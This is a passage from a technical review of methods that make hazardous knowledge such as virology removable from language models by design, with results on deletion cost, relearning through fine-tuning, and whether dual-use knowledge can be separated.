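Cloud and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss on virology text by 1.69, but it also raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, evidently because the rest of the model had come to rely on them. A short round of fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two virology examples, a very weak attempt to recover the knowledge, the virology loss was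 still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text.

Training the core without the modules on some batches prevents much of this dependence. In GRAM's experiments on children's stories, deleting all the modules cut the core's compute ratio to 0.79 when a randomly chosen module had been active for every batch of general text. When a module had been active for only 40% to 80% of those batches, the ratio was about 0.93 whether or not a module was in use.

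A reserve in a language model might run out of capacity, as HAT and PackNet could. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Even before deletion, the model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. A version with 256 reserved units had a penalty of 30% before deletion and still had one of 88% after. But this version also let biology text update some shared weights, so the improvement may not have come from the larger reserve. Roland and colleagues had to shrink their modules from 10% to 1.25% of the layer's width to get good results with half the labels missing. This suggests that a reserve can also be too large, though they changed the size of the core at the same time.

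Sharing the reserve is another option. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and made each article removable. In every layer, an article uses 500 units that all articles share and 100 more from a pool of 8,000, chosen at random based on its title. Giving each article its own 100 units would have required 600 million units per layer. Instead, an average pool unit serves about 75,000 articles. Two articles have only one or two pool units in common on average, so deleting one article's 100 pool units should barely affect any other article.

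This design again requires a task label for each input, to determine which article's units to switch on. When an article is off limits, the researchers switch on the units of the most similar article instead.

PackNet did badly when it had to free whole filters from a finished network. Coarse units seem to work much better in language models if the developer reserves them from the start. SGTM sets aside whole units and attention heads with a compute penalty of about 5%, and GRAM uses entire modules.

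Separating the knowledge too strictly does cost accuracy. On children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often text on a removable topic could update GRAM's shared core:

| Compute ratio | Core never updated | Core always updated |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Topics kept | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Topics removed | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them | 0.78 | 0.97 |

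The shared core module helped the model learn everything, including the topics to be removed. DEMix, an older method that gives each topic its own expert and has no shared core, scored only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it kept. Each expert had to learn basic language separately, and the experts for the removable topics had little text to learn it from.

**Relearning.** In the same experiments, fine-tuning on 128 short passages about a topic raised the compute ratio from 0.78 to 0.87 for a model never trained on the topic, and from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM. Deletion leaves knowledge of ordinary language in place, which is most of what a model needs for a new story topic.

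Biology was much harder to relearn. The Wikipedia model filtered for biology alone needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, and the strictly filtered one needed 92 million. Knowing the related fields therefore saved only about 8%, and some of that saving may have come from biology in the articles on those fields. The whole corpus contained only about 137 million tokens of biology. Shared features may help an attacker less with a specialised subject than the image experiments suggested, at least in small models.

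### Can hazardous knowledge be separated at all?

The main objection to all of these methods is that hazardous knowledge may not be cleanly separable from harmless knowledge. Much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine, for example, would also help someone make a weapon. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary, sentence structure and lines of reasoning, so training against one damages the other. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible with any method when the two overlap heavily.

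The damage can be large. In the REX experiments, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after deletion and cleanup on the biology and health subjects of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 85.8% with RMU alone. On all other subjects, the two versions were within a point of each other. On Qwen, Jin and colleagues report that removing the new experts lowers the overall MMLU score by less than 3 points, but the score fell by 5.2 points compared with the original model. Across the three models, biology and health accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss, although they make up 15% of the questions.

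One reply is that the alternatives are worse. Cloud and colleagues argue that a narrow filter may leave enough general biology for a model to work out the dangerous parts, while a broad one makes the model useless for biology. They claim only that routing might improve this trade-off, not that it avoids it. The Wikipedia experiment supports them to some extent, since SGTM removed at least as much biology as the strict filter and did much less damage to knowledge of related fields. But that experiment targeted all of biology. It didn't test the harder problem of removing the dangerous part and keeping the rest.

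Developers could also reduce the loss of harmless knowledge by giving the complete model to people who need it. A hospital or vaccine laboratory would get the virology module, and the public would not. GRAM suits this well because its modules can be kept or removed in any combination, so four modules give sixteen versions of one model. This doesn't help if the complete weights are public, and everyone outside the trusted group still loses the harmless knowledge stored with the hazardous kind.

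Ghosal and colleagues instead let training determine the boundary between removable and shared knowledge. When they switched off an article's own units, the model mostly lost facts that appeared only in that article and kept facts that other articles also contained. The result closely matched a model retrained without the article. This suits copyright claims and privacy requests, but it is less suitable for hazardous knowledge, because a dangerous fact that appears in many papers would count as shared and remain in the model.

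Cloud and colleagues also speculate that a disposition may be easier to isolate than a capability. A security researcher and a criminal hacker have many of the same skills, so a developer might leave the skills alone and remove the model's tendency to use them for harm. Cloud and colleagues warn that further training could bring such a tendency back, which makes this approach poorly suited to models that anyone can download and fine-tune.
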